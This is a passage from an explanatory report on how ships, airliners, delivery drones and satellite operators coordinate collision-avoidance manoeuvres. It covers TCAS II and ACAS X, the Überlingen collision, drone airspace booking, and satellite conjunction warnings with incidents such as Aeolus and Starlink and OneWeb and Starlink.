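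VDES equipment must also be able to verify digital signatures, which makes it harder to send false positions in another ship's name. A receiver can use a signature to check who sent a route and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the ship will follow it.

Ships that share their routes may still choose conflicting ones. For example, ship A might send ship B a new route with a turn to starboard while B, responding to A's old route, sends A a new route of its own. Both messages are accurate, but the new routes may conflict. To resolve this, the ships would need a way to propose, accept and refuse changes, and a rule for what to do if no reply comes. The VDES standards specify the radio equipment and leave such a procedure to others.

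*Ship-to-ship dialogues and agreements for collision risk reduction* proposes a system in which ships would first compare their information about the situation and then choose manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs and do not conflict. On a crewed ship, the system would advise the officer on watch. On an uncrewed ship, it would send the manoeuvre to the controls. The proposal is unusual because it covers both kinds of ship. Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen (2022) point out in *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that very few studies of collision-avoidance programs consider exchanges between ships, and those that do usually consider only autonomous ships using AIS.

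Practical work has gone further on Dutch inland waterways. The *Definition study on intention sharing in inland shipping* proposes that vessels send a few points on their route by AIS and exchange the details through a server. It stresses that this will work only if systems from different suppliers can communicate. A 2025 talk in the Autonomous Ship Conference session *Can ships talk?* announced a large trial across suppliers for the second half of that year.

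Ships will not be able to assume that nearby ships carry VDES. In its summary of the May session, IMO (2026) describes VDES as an alternative to AIS under new regulations due to take effect on 1 January 2028, so a ship that carries only AIS will still comply. Any protocol built on VDES would therefore need to fall back on the ordinary COLREGs when the other ship does not respond.

### Whether to change the collision regulations

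Before writing the Code, the IMO reviewed its existing rules to see how they would apply to autonomous ships. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) reports that the IMO concluded the COLREGs should remain the reference point and keep as much of their present content as possible. The IMO favoured new interpretations for automated ships with seafarers on board, and amendments for those without.

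The best reason to leave the regulations alone is that a convention works because everyone follows the same one. If autonomous ships had different duties, A's crew would need to know who was steering B, and might act wrongly if it missed a special light or the light had failed. Deciding which ships should show such a light is also hard, because under the MASS Code a ship may switch between autonomous navigation, remote control and a crew on the bridge during a single voyage. Other crews might even exploit the light by cutting across the ship's bow, expecting a cautious program to yield. The officers in Hannaford and colleagues' survey objected to numerical thresholds, saying that the right distance depends on the ship, the place and the weather.

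The MarineLink article proposes amendments that would add special lights, shapes and sound signals for autonomous operation, and a new AIS designation. It also proposes an annex of technical requirements, with thresholds for detecting other ships and keeping away from them, and set points for deciding when to manoeuvre.

US courts have held that a ship is "in sight" only if a human eye can see it. On that reading, two ships with nobody on board could never be in sight of each other. On a clear day, neither the rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters nor the rule for fog would apply to them. Reinterpreting the rules may not be enough to fix this. According to the article, the COLREGs allow only narrow exemptions for lights, shapes and sound equipment, so other changes require an amendment.

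A program needs a number to define "nearly ahead". If the regulations don't supply one, each manufacturer will choose its own, and two ships' programs may differ on whether the ships are meeting head-on. An annex could set one limit for all programs and leave human officers free to use their judgement.

The argument for common numbers seems stronger than the argument for special lights. Common numbers would prevent some clashes between programs without giving crews anything new to learn, although a program could still misjudge a crew that uses a different threshold. A light is useful only if it leads a crew to act differently, as it might by reminding them to check that the other ship has responded to a whistle signal. But if the light changed which ship had to give way, there would be two sets of rules at sea.

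### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The IMO began its review in 2018, and the voluntary Code took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO plans to start drafting a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as its target for adoption and accepted that it might have to reconsider.

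Before then, governments are supposed to gather evidence in an "experience-building phase". In May the working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase would work. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the committee had not yet decided. The proposed tasks for that meeting include designing a report form and choosing what data governments should collect.

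That choice will affect what the IMO can learn about coordination. Few autonomous ships are in service. Japan's MEGURI 2040, one of the larger projects, is running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Encounters between ships with different manufacturers' programs may be rare for years, so governments might have to stage some to test how well the programs handle them.

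## How aircraft and delivery drones agree on a manoeuvre

Airliners have been able to agree on a manoeuvre for more than thirty years, while the MASS Code gives ships no procedure for doing so. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the two systems make their advice compatible. The United States made TCAS II compulsory at the end of 1993 for airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. It works independently of air traffic control and is meant as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

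### Measuring danger in seconds

Every airliner carries a transponder, a radio device that replies when another station queries it. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, TCAS II works out the distance to another aircraft from the delay before its transponder replies, and reads the aircraft's altitude from the reply itself. TCAS II repeats the measurement about once a second and can track at least 30 aircraft, normally out to 14 nautical miles.

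TCAS II then estimates the time to the closest approach. In the simplest version, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. At cruising altitude, pilots hear "traffic, traffic" up to 48 seconds before the closest approach and receive an instruction to manoeuvre, called a *resolution advisory*, up to 35 seconds before it. These times are shorter closer to the ground.

Simple division fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.6 nautical miles, and a slight turn at that distance could cause a collision almost at once. TCAS II therefore shortens the distance before dividing:

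*t* = (*r* − *D*²/*r*)/*c*

Here *r* is the distance, *c* is the closing speed and *D* is a safety distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude. The slow overtaking now triggers an advisory at 1.4 miles. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots get one at 8.9 miles, only slightly more than the 8.75 miles given by simple division.

TCAS II also checks whether the aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be. It has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it can't detect that a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below another. This is a common cause of unnecessary advisories. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories occur while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers are supposed to maintain.

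### Choosing opposite directions

TCAS II chooses a direction by predicting where its own aircraft would be at the closest approach if the pilot took five seconds to react and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet a minute. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from their closest approach. If one climbs, it gains about 710 feet, more than the 600 feet that TCAS II aims for at cruising altitude. If the other also descends, the vertical gap is about 1,420 feet, but if both climb, the gap stays at zero.

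The systems prevent this with a short message. When the first aircraft's system chooses "climb", it sends the other a message that means "do not pass above". The other system must check for such a message before it chooses, so it picks "descend". The two systems usually detect the danger at slightly different moments, and the first to detect it chooses first. Each system repeats its message at least once a second while the danger lasts.

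Each aircraft announces its intended manoeuvre without bargaining, and EUROCONTROL warns that "coordination" may be a misleading word for this. An announcement is enough because neither crew has much reason to prefer one direction. It would not end a standoff between two satellite operators, because each would announce that it did not intend to move its satellite.

Occasionally both systems choose "climb" in the same second. Each aircraft's transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice. The other detects the clash and switches to "descend" about a second later.

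The address is close to the perfectly arbitrary label that Maynard Smith and Parker could not find among animals, because it has nothing to do with the aircraft's size, speed or fuel. An airline with low addresses always wins these ties, but it gains almost nothing by winning, so nobody has a reason to oppose the rule. The addresses must be unique, because TCAS II ignores any aircraft with the same address as its own. EUROCONTROL mentions rare cases of aircraft flying with the wrong address.

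The systems keep checking whether the advice is working. They can call for a steeper climb, tell the pilots to level off, or reverse the direction. When a change in the encounter calls for a reversal, generally only the aircraft with the lower address may start it, and the other must then follow. Without this rule, both might reverse at once and be back on course to collide.

The full exchange is unusual. A study of 9 million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe found one advisory for every 7,250 hours. Both crews received an advisory in only 170 of 1,072 encounters. Often one aircraft manoeuvres early enough that the other never needs an advisory.

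### What ACAS X changes

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. The designers supply a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, such as a near-collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversal. The computer then finds the action with the best expected result in each situation. In flight, the system estimates both aircraft's positions and speeds about once a second, allows for sensor errors, and looks up the best action in the table.

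ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, exchanges compatible messages with TCAS II. The two systems may classify the same encounter differently, one as dangerous and the other as safe, but once both give advice, their shared message and tie-break rule keep them from directing both aircraft the same way.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the two systems using recorded and simulated European encounters. The first row of the table shows how much of the original collision risk remains with each system.

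| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk remaining if pilots follow the advice | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Advisories in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters without a traffic warning at least 5 seconds before the advisory (other aircraft unequipped) | 71 | 104 |

ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer when pilots followed the advice, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60% fewer advisories. *Proposal for Amendment ACAS X*, from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), reports similar American results, with about 20% fewer near-collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

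Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II did slightly better than the new system, ACAS Xa, when both aircraft had collision-avoidance equipment. ACAS Xa also gave no advisory in some very close encounters, but the aircraft in all of them were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories.

A bigger reason for caution is that the 4.9% and the figures beside it are for pilots who respond promptly and correctly, and real pilots often don't. In the European radar data, crews were following only 55% of first advisories correctly after eight seconds. In the other cases they responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all. Better pilot responses might therefore save more lives than better software, although judging by the 47% figure, ACAS Xa also seems to cope better with a crew that does nothing.

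ICAO has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II since November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels while a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board flew west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, where controllers in Zurich managed the airspace. Both carried working TCAS II equipment.

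The German air accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes a control room with most of its safeguards missing. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Work on the radar system had disabled the visual warning of conflicts, and the controller didn't know this. The main telephone lines were also down. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

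The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS II: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS II: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS II: "descend"; the crew obeys | TCAS II: "climb"; the crew has just begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS II: "increase descent" | |
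| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its descent to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS II: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS II was calling for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot questioned the descent again, without success. The controller then made matters worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The controller also missed the Boeing's report, partly because another aircraft was calling on a different frequency. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

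### Two authorities, one manoeuvre

TCAS II chose opposite directions for the two aircraft, as designed. The controller's instruction was late, but it would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the two crews followed different plans. The next table gives rough vertical gaps at the crossing point, based on the Tupolev's actual descent and the standard manoeuvre that TCAS II assumes.

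| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends | About 1,100 feet (the controller's plan) | None (what happened) |
| Tupolev climbs | About 700 feet | About 1,400 feet (the TCAS II plan) |

The BFU lists the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the collision. But the wording of the crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international rules, national rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, so one crew could reasonably follow the controller while another, trained on different documents, followed the advisory.

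The controller could see both aircraft on radar but did not know what TCAS II had advised. TCAS II had data on its own instruction to the other aircraft but could not receive the controller's instructions. Only the Tupolev's crew had heard both instructions, and it had about half a minute to choose between them. The crew does not seem to have realised that an instruction to climb probably meant that the other aircraft was being told to descend.

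This had nearly happened before, in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners carrying a total of 677 people both descended, one crew following a controller's instruction and the other an advisory. Last-second manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people.

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow an advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it. Under the current rule, pilots must follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They report "TCAS RA" to the controller, who must then stop giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path. The controller takes over again once the crew reports that the aircraft is clear of the conflict.

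TCAS II can give a worse instruction than a controller would, because it covers less of the traffic and may send an aircraft towards a third one that it has not detected. The case for giving it priority is that only TCAS II gives both crews matching instructions within a second or so, and it is safer for them to follow a somewhat worse shared plan than two good plans that are incompatible.

The rule still has a gap, because a controller usually learns of an advisory only when the pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically.

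Engineers also had to change the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advice if an aircraft did not respond, but it failed to do so when the two descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. EUROCONTROL counted eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision. The current version, 7.1, detects this situation and reverses the advice to the crew that is obeying, so that it fits what the other aircraft is actually doing.

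### How delivery drones book their airspace

Small delivery drones cannot use TCAS II. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where these drones fly, and it is designed for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet a minute. ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones, has had a technical standard since December 2022, but Europe had not approved it by April 2025. It relies mainly on the positions that other aircraft broadcast, so false satellite-navigation signals could lead to bad advice.

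Drone operators therefore try to remove conflicts before take-off. The main technical standard for this is ASTM F3548-21, which sets out how the traffic services of rival operators exchange plans. Each service describes a flight as one or more blocks of airspace with start and end times.

Suppose company A has booked a block of airspace above a shopping centre from 10:00 to 10:04, and company B wants to cross it at 10:03. B's service first checks a shared index, which lists only that A has a flight in the area and the address of A's service. B's service then gets the details of the plan from A's service and finds that the two flights overlap in space and time. B must leave later, fly at a different height or go round.

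Once B has found a free route, its service enters the flight in the index. It must also supply the current version code of every nearby plan, which proves that it has retrieved them all. If A and B plan at the same moment, without either having the other's plan, and the index accepts A's entry first, it will reject B's entry for lacking the code for A's plan. B then has to check the nearby plans again. The order of entry settles the tie, as the address does for airliners, but unlike with airliners, the winner benefits, because the loser has to change its route.

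Regulators can give some flights a higher priority. An ambulance service that needs A's block may plan a flight through it. A's service receives a notice, and if A's drone has not yet taken off, A must change the plan before the drone can leave. Under the European Union's drone traffic regulation, 2021/664, services give priority to special operations such as police and medical flights, and treat other requests as first come, first served.

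First come, first served is simple, but it rewards operators for booking airspace early and booking more than they need. A company could reserve large blocks for flights it may never make. Regulators may need to limit the size and duration of bookings, or penalise operators that leave them unused.

If a plan changes, the operator's service checks the new version for conflicts and notifies other services subscribed to updates about the area. If a drone strays outside its block, its service reports that it is off plan and shares where the drone may go. Each operator then has to decide whether to hold, reroute or land its own drones, because the standard does not choose a manoeuvre.

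Rival companies already use this method. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two of them, Wing and Zipline, to fly deliveries beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace around Dallas, with their traffic services keeping the flights apart.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, to replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Operators would have to use approved services to check for conflicts before take-off and to monitor whether drones keep to their plans. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions, but in many places they would not have to give way to other crewed aircraft. Basing right of way on broadcasts is sensible because drones can detect an aircraft more easily when it broadcasts, and the rule gives pilots a reason to do so.

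The European regulation has applied since January 2023, but only in zones that a country has designated for drone traffic services. Crewed aircraft that enter such a zone without receiving air traffic control services must make themselves electronically visible.

### What makes agreement possible

TCAS II works between aircraft with different owners because regulators removed most of the differences in their equipment. Four manufacturers sell the equipment, but all use the same collision-avoidance and coordination logic and must meet a common standard before their equipment can be certified. Europe requires TCAS II or ACAS Xa on every crewed civil aeroplane that weighs more than 5,700 kilograms or is allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. Satellite operators have no such common equipment, and developers of AI agents are still choosing among message protocols.

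An American scientist proposed the time-based calculation in 1956, the year two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Congress did not require collision-avoidance equipment until after another collision, in California in 1986. Airlines could agree on the technology, but it took a regulator and a series of disasters to get it on board every large aircraft.

Compulsory equipment doesn't help if somebody switches it off. In 2006 a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew noticing, which made the jet invisible to the TCAS II of an oncoming Boeing 737. The two collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. In the European radar data, about 1.4% of flights had TCAS II out of service, and another 0.6% had it set to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions.

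The airliners' problem is also manageable because they usually meet in pairs. Fewer than 1% of advisories involve more than one threat. When several aircraft meet, each pair exchanges messages separately and TCAS II looks for one manoeuvre that works for all of them, though this may leave a smaller gap than intended. Crowded skies also reduce TCAS II's range to as little as 4.5 miles, because the systems limit their transmissions to avoid jamming one another.

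Booking airspace works better when there are many drones, since one booked block keeps out all the others. But it wastes space, because the block stays closed to ordinary flights until the booking ends, even though the drone may cross it in seconds.

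## How satellite operators learn of a close approach, and how warnings have failed

A satellite operator usually learns of danger from someone else's forecast, made hours or days ahead, whereas an airliner's TCAS II measures the distance to other aircraft itself, about once a second. The forecast predicts a *conjunction*, which is a close approach between two objects in orbit. Most conjunctions turn out to be harmless, and the main difficulty is identifying the few that are dangerous.

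### From tracking to a new flight path

Ground radars and telescopes measure an object's position as it passes overhead. D'Amico and colleagues explain that analysts fit an orbit to these measurements and calculate how gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight will change it. Active satellites can add their own GPS readings. The result is a predicted position with a margin of error, which is much larger for old debris than for a well-tracked satellite.

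The US Space Force then screens the predictions. Several times a day, it compares each of about 47,000 catalogued objects with all the others, or about 1.1 billion pairs, according to Kruczek's *The 300,000 Swerves Keeping Low Earth Orbit From Crashing*. Operators can also submit an ephemeris, their own file of predicted positions, for screening. This matters most when a satellite is about to manoeuvre, because radar can't detect a burn before it happens.

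Before two objects pass close to each other, the Space Force sends their operators a *conjunction data message*. It lists the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in each position and the probability of collision. The Space Force sends further messages as new tracking data arrive. Kruczek reports that tens of thousands of these messages go out each day, nearly all about approaches that need no action. Goldman (2021), SpaceX's director of satellite policy, wrote to the US communications regulator that an alert at the time required an approach within 72 hours, a predicted miss of less than a kilometre and a probability of collision above 1 in 10,000.

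Each operator compares the probability of a collision with its own threshold. If it decides to move, it plans a burn, predicts the new path and has that path screened too, in case it passes close to another object. It should then publish the new ephemeris so that other operators can plan around it, but sharing is largely voluntary.

### How uncertainty changes the probability

Suppose two satellites are due to miss each other by 500 metres. The probability of a collision depends on how far that forecast might be wrong. Let *d* be the predicted miss distance, *R* the combined radius of the two satellites and σ the combined uncertainty in their positions, as a standard deviation. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is approximately

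*P* = (*R*²/2σ²) × e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

The first factor compares the size of the satellites with the area over which the errors spread. The second accounts for the distance between the predicted positions. The table uses a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres throughout.

| Uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
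| 100 metres | 1 in 54 million | No | No |
| 200 metres | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 350 metres | 1 in 6,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 metres | 1 in 8,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 kilometres | 1 in 83,000 | No | Yes |
| 10 kilometres | 1 in 2 million | No | Yes |

The collision probability peaks when σ is about 0.7 times the miss distance. It falls if tracking is much better, because operators can be confident that the satellites will miss, and also if tracking is much worse, because the satellites could be almost anywhere in a large area and are unlikely to be in the same place. A low probability can therefore mean either that the satellites are safe or that their positions are poorly known.

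Uncertainty usually shrinks as the approach gets nearer, so an operator moves up the table from the bottom. The collision probability rises past the customary threshold and then falls sharply, even though the predicted miss distance stays the same. An operator that sees 1 in 6,800 the day before can't tell whether the next message will report a lower probability or a smaller miss distance. Waiting may save fuel, but it leaves less time to act.

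The calculation also goes wrong if an operator understates its uncertainty. In the table, claiming 100 metres when the true figure is 350 would hide a risk that calls for action. When the predicted miss is short, the same mistake causes false alarms. For a predicted miss of 60 metres, the formula gives a collision probability of about 1 in 100 if σ is 50 metres, but only 1 in 5,000 if σ is 500 metres.

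### When the other side doesn't know about a manoeuvre

Suppose two satellites are due to reach the same point at the same moment. If each operator raises its satellite by 350 metres without telling the other, the satellites will still be on course to collide. Two copies of the same collision-avoidance program could cause this, since each would calculate the same best manoeuvre from the same data.

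A manoeuvre can also endanger a satellite that was never at risk. In low orbit, speeding up by only 10 centimetres a second raises a satellite by about 350 metres half an orbit later. A higher orbit takes longer to complete, so the satellite falls behind its old forecast. The gap grows at about three times the change in speed, or 26 kilometres a day in this case. Anyone still using the old forecast will look for the satellite in the wrong place. Kruczek cites an analysis by the tracking company COMSPOC in which one avoidance manoeuvre produced errors of up to 40 kilometres and made forecasts unreliable for several days.

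### Aeolus and Starlink 44, 2019

In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that the European Space Agency's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might pass dangerously close to Starlink 44 on 2 September. ESA (2019) reports that the agency contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and that SpaceX answered within a day that it had no plan to act at that point. The next evening, the probability of a collision passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA commanded Aeolus to climb 350 metres. The satellite fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted approach.

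ESA had tried to reach SpaceX again but got no reply. According to SpaceX's account in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the two teams had last exchanged emails when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and both had thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. US updates later raised the probability to about 1 in 590, but SpaceX said a bug in its paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the correspondence about the increase. Otherwise, it said, it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

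Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that nobody was at fault. In Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*, he even welcomes SpaceX's inaction, because only one satellite needed to move and ESA knew that the other would stay put. But ESA was relying on an answer that SpaceX had given before the risk rose, which did not commit SpaceX to holding course later. If SpaceX's operator had seen the new probability but missed ESA's messages, both satellites might have moved. SpaceNews quotes Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, in 2021 calling the incident a close call in which "coordination did not work very well", though ESA and SpaceX had cooperated closely since then.

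### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, 2021

OneWeb, a satellite internet company that competes with Starlink, launched 36 satellites in March 2021. On 30 March the US military predicted that one of them, still climbing to its final orbit, would pass about 60 metres from a Starlink satellite on 3 April. The military estimated the chance of a collision at 1.3%.

According to Goldman's letter, SpaceX answered OneWeb's first email within minutes. On a call on 2 April, OneWeb acknowledged that its ephemerides understated their uncertainty, so SpaceX distrusted the high collision probabilities calculated from them. Separate tracking by the company LeoLabs showed a low risk. SpaceX offered to move its satellite, but the two sides agreed to wait for the next official message.

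It had still not arrived when they spoke again less than two hours later. SpaceX wanted to keep waiting, since its satellites normally manoeuvred only about 12 hours before an approach. OneWeb needed longer to plan a burn, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to switch off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance system, which SpaceX did. The request made sense because it made the Starlink satellite a dependable stand-on agent that would hold its course.

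The estimated risk in the next official message was below the usual thresholds, but OneWeb went ahead with its manoeuvre. The satellites passed 1,120 metres apart by the military's measurement and 1,072 metres apart by LeoLabs's. SpaceX concluded that there had been no close call.

OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a different account. According to him, SpaceX said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and so switched the system off. SpaceX said OneWeb had offered to retract this. OneWeb denied offering to and stood by its account.

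SpaceX's account of the switch-off is more convincing, partly because McLaughlin had earlier told The Verge that SpaceX disabled the system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely. But the final distance doesn't prove that OneWeb was wrong to move, since it was measured after the manoeuvre and OneWeb had to decide before the better data arrived. Both companies also had reasons to publicise their own version, because OneWeb was opposing SpaceX's request to the US regulator to put more satellites in lower orbits.

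### China's space station, 2021

China moved its space station twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. Its formal complaint, in the United Nations' *Renseignements fournis conformément au Traité sur les principes régissant les activités* (2021), cites a treaty duty to report dangers to astronauts. On 1 July the station avoided Starlink-1095, which had descended from 555 kilometres to about 382. On 21 October it avoided Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously. China's controllers did not know how the satellite would manoeuvre and found the errors in its predicted orbit hard to assess.

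The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reproduces the American reply. US Space Command had sent no emergency warning because it had not found a significant probability of collision in either case. DefenceTalk reports that China's foreign ministry rejected this reasoning and said that the United States could not set emergency thresholds on its own.

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell checked public orbital data and found that both approaches had happened as China described. Without the station's manoeuvres, the passes would have been within about a kilometre. The American estimate could still be right, because a pass at that distance can carry very little risk when tracking is precise and the satellite's plans are known. Controllers who don't know those plans face much more uncertainty and may reasonably move their spacecraft.

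McDowell's analysis also suggests that Starlink-1095 made a small avoidance burn in July, at around the same time as the crewed station. If so, both operators moved their spacecraft to avoid a collision without telling each other.

China said the American side had not answered its emails, while Washington said it knew of no attempt at contact before the complaint. China's ministry described sending the emails after the incidents, so even by its account nobody had coordinated the manoeuvres beforehand. SpaceX was checking its satellites' paths against the station's and passing information to the US State Department, but Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that he did not know what happened to the information after that.

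In February 2022, US officials told Breaking Defense that they had asked China for its calculations and for a contact for its human spaceflight team. The same month, China began publishing the station's basic orbital data every day. SatNews (2026) reports that a Chinese representative cited the 2021 incidents again at a UN Security Council meeting around the turn of 2026.

### Finding someone who can answer

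The UN's space office has had to pass on warnings when operators could not find each other. *Statement by Aarti Holla-Maini* (Holla-Maini, 2025), by the office's director, describes two cases within six months. In one, an American and a Chinese satellite were due to pass about 3 kilometres apart, and it was unclear whom to contact in China. In the other, a Malaysian satellite that could not manoeuvre was due to pass 75 metres from a North Korean one within 24 hours. The office relayed the warning to North Korea, whose operator moved its satellite. Holla-Maini told governments that the office was not a hotline and asked them to set up an international committee for the job.

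Direct contact between China and the United States has improved a little. For years NASA would write to China offering to move its own satellite while the Chinese one held still. China's space agency made the same offer to NASA for the first time in October 2025, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.

Even a perfect warning cannot prevent a collision if neither object can manoeuvre. Payload's *A Satellite Conjunction Scare Marks an “Inflection Point” in Collision Risk* describes how a NASA research satellite and a defunct Soviet spy satellite, neither able to manoeuvre, passed within 20 metres of each other in February 2024.

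### A newly launched satellite and Starlink-6079, December 2025

On 12 December 2025 a satellite from a Chinese Kinetica-1 rocket passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 kilometres. The rocket had released nine satellites a few days earlier. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with operators of existing satellites.

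CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it chooses its launch times with a tracking system that checks for known satellites and debris. It added that the pass, if confirmed, happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when the launch mission was long over. TechSpot, which quotes both statements, reports that McDowell found the response reasonable.

The two accounts are compatible. A safe launch window protects other satellites during the launch, but does little for a satellite that is in orbit two days later and may not yet be in the catalogue. By then its owner is the one who can supply an ephemeris. Nicolls did not identify the satellite, so it isn't clear which owner should have done so. The 200-metre figure comes from SpaceX alone.

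To handle this gap for its own launches, SpaceX says it releases satellites at an average altitude of around 300 kilometres, where there are few others, and obtains temporary catalogue numbers in advance. It then uploads ephemerides (predicted positions) as soon as it can. This takes several hours because the satellites must first report their positions, and the military's screening runs only every eight hours.

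### A 60-metre pass and the Stargaze system

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes another case from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite, and the estimated risk was zero. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, cutting the predicted miss distance to about 60 metres. The other satellite's operator was not sharing ephemerides, but SpaceX detected the manoeuvre, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour of detection and removed the risk.

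SpaceX does not name the operator, give its side or state the size of the burn, but a small burn could have been enough. If the satellites were separated mostly along the other satellite's path, changing that satellite's speed by 17 centimetres a second would shift it by 9 kilometres in five hours. The operator may not have known that its satellite was heading towards another one.

SpaceX found the manoeuvre with Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the star trackers on its own satellites. Star trackers are small cameras that use the stars in view to determine which way a satellite is pointing, but they also capture other satellites and debris that cross their field of view. SpaceX collects about 30 million of these sightings a day from nearly 30,000 cameras, uses the sightings to estimate orbits, and screens for close approaches within minutes. Conventional systems observe many objects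 only a few times a day, and their screening takes hours.

SpaceX announced that from spring 2026 it would send free warnings based on Stargaze to operators that submit their own ephemerides, which gives operators a reason to share them. But Stargaze is an awkward basis for a common warning system, because SpaceX owns more than half of all active satellites and would be assessing many encounters in which it has a stake. In a dispute like the one with OneWeb, SpaceX could own one of the satellites and also be the main source of evidence.

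SpaceX could also change the terms or withdraw the service, and an undetected error in Stargaze would affect every operator that relied on it alone. Operators can reduce these risks by using other sources as well. In the OneWeb case, LeoLabs's figures were useful because neither company had produced them. Chinese operators may be reluctant to use Stargaze because their government has complained about Starlink's military uses.

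### Who shares flight paths

A camera can only observe a burn after it has started, so fast detection doesn't replace an operator's own plans. SpaceX publishes Starlink ephemerides every hour and wants others to do the same. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Nicolls showed a chart of organisations that do not share theirs at a space congress in Turkey in October 2026. Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but some in the United States, Europe and Japan also did not share. Sayers suspects political rivalry, though the operators have given no official reason. Operators of military satellites have an obvious motive for secrecy.

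SpaceX told WFTV that tracking systems can lose a manoeuvring satellite for hours or days if its operator doesn't share its flight path. In its July 2026 filing with the US communications regulator, SpaceX adds that some operators stop uploading predicted paths, called ephemerides, for long periods, share them only before planned manoeuvres, or send them too late for anyone to screen. It wants regulators to check the quality of ephemerides as well as whether operators provide them. That seems right, since a wrong ephemeris given with high confidence can mislead other operators more than a missing one.

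### Counting the manoeuvres

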